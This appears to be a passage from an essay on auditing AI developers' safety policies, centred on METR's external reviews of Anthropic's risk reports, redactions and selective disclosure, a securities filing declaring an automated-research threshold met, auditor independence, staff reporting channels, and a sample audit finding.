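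External reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports receive each report with only legally necessary redactions, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They assess the evidence, the reasoning and whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable. They must keep confidential information secret but may otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewer.

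Anthropic has to hold this review only when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out so much that readers couldn't meaningfully judge the conclusions. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, so if it wrongly decides that none has, it also avoids the compulsory review that might have corrected the mistake. The trust can limit this problem by requesting a review at any time, and Anthropic appears to have sought several reviews that the policy did not require.

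One of these covered the section on automated research in the February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with this conclusion but found that the report did not adequately support it. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the report, but evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own evaluations, persuaded it.

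METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one, a mistake that a hash check would not have caught. When Anthropic prepared to correct its report, METR published an updated review alongside the original review and advised readers to refer to the original. Readers could therefore see METR's assessment of the report it first received.

### METR's November 2026 assessments

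METR had much better access for its next assessment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Brinsa reports that they did not ask to try the unreleased models themselves.

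METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, and its team was not unanimous. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

Readers can check only part of the case for this estimate. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic told them it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

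On the same day, METR published a second assessment, which compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic had written that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

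In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public sentence about the acceleration was consistent with a figure of 1.97, so it wasn't false, but it could lead readers to think the acceleration was smaller. METR suggested that "roughly double" would have been more informative. Anthropic also left out its doubt about whether the acceleration had already passed two, the figure that mattered under its policy. This is a mild case of selective disclosure, and only someone who had read both versions could have found it.

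### The securities filing

One way for Anthropic to reach the threshold in its policy is to "observe or expect" AI progress at double the normal rate, if automated research is plausibly responsible for much of the increase. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the November assessment that the company had already reached it, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.)

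On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessments, Anthropic declared the threshold met in an amended securities filing. It based the declaration on its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

The filing does not necessarily contradict the August report, because Anthropic may have formed its expectations after the report was published. An auditor could check by finding out when someone at the company first forecast that progress would double. If that forecast existed in August, the public report should have mentioned it. Anthropic also revised the threshold's wording on 8 July, a week before the date of the models in METR's review, so the auditor should check which version the company's evaluators applied.

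The filing also leaves some doubt about whether the next external review is required. The policy requires one when a report on a model that has crossed the threshold is heavily redacted. Anthropic could argue that none of its current models has crossed it, because the filing relies on future ones. It would be simpler and more reassuring for the company to treat the review as compulsory from now on.

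### Independence and redaction

An auditor that depends on a client's fees may hesitate to criticize the client. METR avoids this problem with Anthropic because it relies on donations and took no payment for the autumn assessment, though Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose all such ties and that companies use standard contract terms, which would keep companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. They also want waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

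METR still depends on Anthropic for access. Anthropic could refuse individual requests during the assessment, and a developer that disliked a report could refuse to take part in the next one. METR acknowledged after a pilot review in 2025 that its methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game them.

A company can also influence an audit through its rights over the text. When METR evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it drafted a summary that Anthropic could review and edit, although METR signed off on the final version (METR, 2026). *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the review altogether. Anthropic did not remove anything, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. For the November assessments, Anthropic could redact non-public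 information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

METR's right to disclose redactions is valuable because readers at least know that they are trusting METR's judgement, which METR said they had to do "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up. The concern about speeding up other developers is reasonable, since publishing the evidence could increase the risk that METR was measuring. But withholding the evidence also benefits Anthropic commercially, so the company should not be the only judge of what to remove.

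One remedy is to give the full report to people who can keep it secret. Brundage and colleagues suggest boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators, while Mowshowitz thinks Congress should demand to see it. The auditor should also publish a hash of the unredacted report, so that if the full text ever becomes public, readers can check that it hasn't been altered.

A company can also leave evidence out of a report without marking a redaction. For its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied substantially on internal tests and a staff survey that it did not publish in full. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that there were no specific redactions to comment on, and that the reviewers had not reviewed whether leaving out this material was appropriate. An auditor's terms of engagement should cover all the evidence the company relied on but left out of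 the report.

### Confidential reports by staff

Staff may know about a test that doesn't appear in any log, run on a computer the auditor doesn't know about. Anthropic's policy lets them report possible violations anonymously or under their own names. The company must investigate each report, document its findings and protect the person who made it from retaliation. A report about the Responsible Scaling Officer must go to at least one board member. The company must promptly tell the board about any confirmed violation that involves a material safety risk, but it can choose whether to tell the public.

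An auditor should read all of these reports, including those the company dismissed, and compare them with the decision log. If an employee reported a skipped evaluation, the log should contain either the evaluation or a waiver. A year with no reports is hard to interpret, because staff may have seen nothing wrong or may not have trusted the reporting system. Private interviews can help the auditor tell which is more likely.

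Employees who receive Anthropic's unredacted risk report can catch selective disclosure that outsiders cannot, and the company expects them to raise concerns if the public version leaves out too much. But the policy does not name any recipient outside the company, so it gives an employee who distrusts both management and the board no one to report to. Anthropic could fix this by letting staff report concerns directly to the outside auditor.

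### When the company wrote the standard

An auditor can certify that a company followed its own policy, but this offers little reassurance if the policy is weak. A company could fail one audit and pass the next by weakening its policy instead of changing its behavior. Every audit report should therefore name the version of the policy it applied and list any changes to the policy since the last audit.

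Vague rules also make auditing harder. Under Anthropic's policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". If the auditor has to accept those calls, the company is partly auditing itself, but if the auditor can reject them, the company can reply that it knows what its own rule means, as OpenAI did over GPT-5.3-Codex. An auditor should accept an interpretation only if the company recorded it before making the decision that depended on it, and should otherwise apply the ordinary meaning of the words.

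Brundage and colleagues want auditors to go beyond the company's own policy, by also measuring its practices against the law and the best practice in the industry. They also want auditors to choose their own tests instead of just confirming the company's. This would let an auditor criticize a weak threshold. It is hard to do at present, because the industry has few agreed standards and its published frameworks score poorly against those of older industries. Until better standards exist, the auditor should keep the findings on compliance separate from any opinion on whether the policy is good enough. For Heron, the report might read:

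> We checked all six entries against hashes that two witnesses gave us, and found no changes. The computing cluster's records show two full test runs, which matches the log. The company broke version 2.1 of its framework by running Heron after 20 May without a full evaluation or a valid waiver. The looser rule that took effect on 18 June does not excuse this. In our opinion, the 50-task recheck was too small to justify the waiver. We did not assess whether 60% is a safe threshold.
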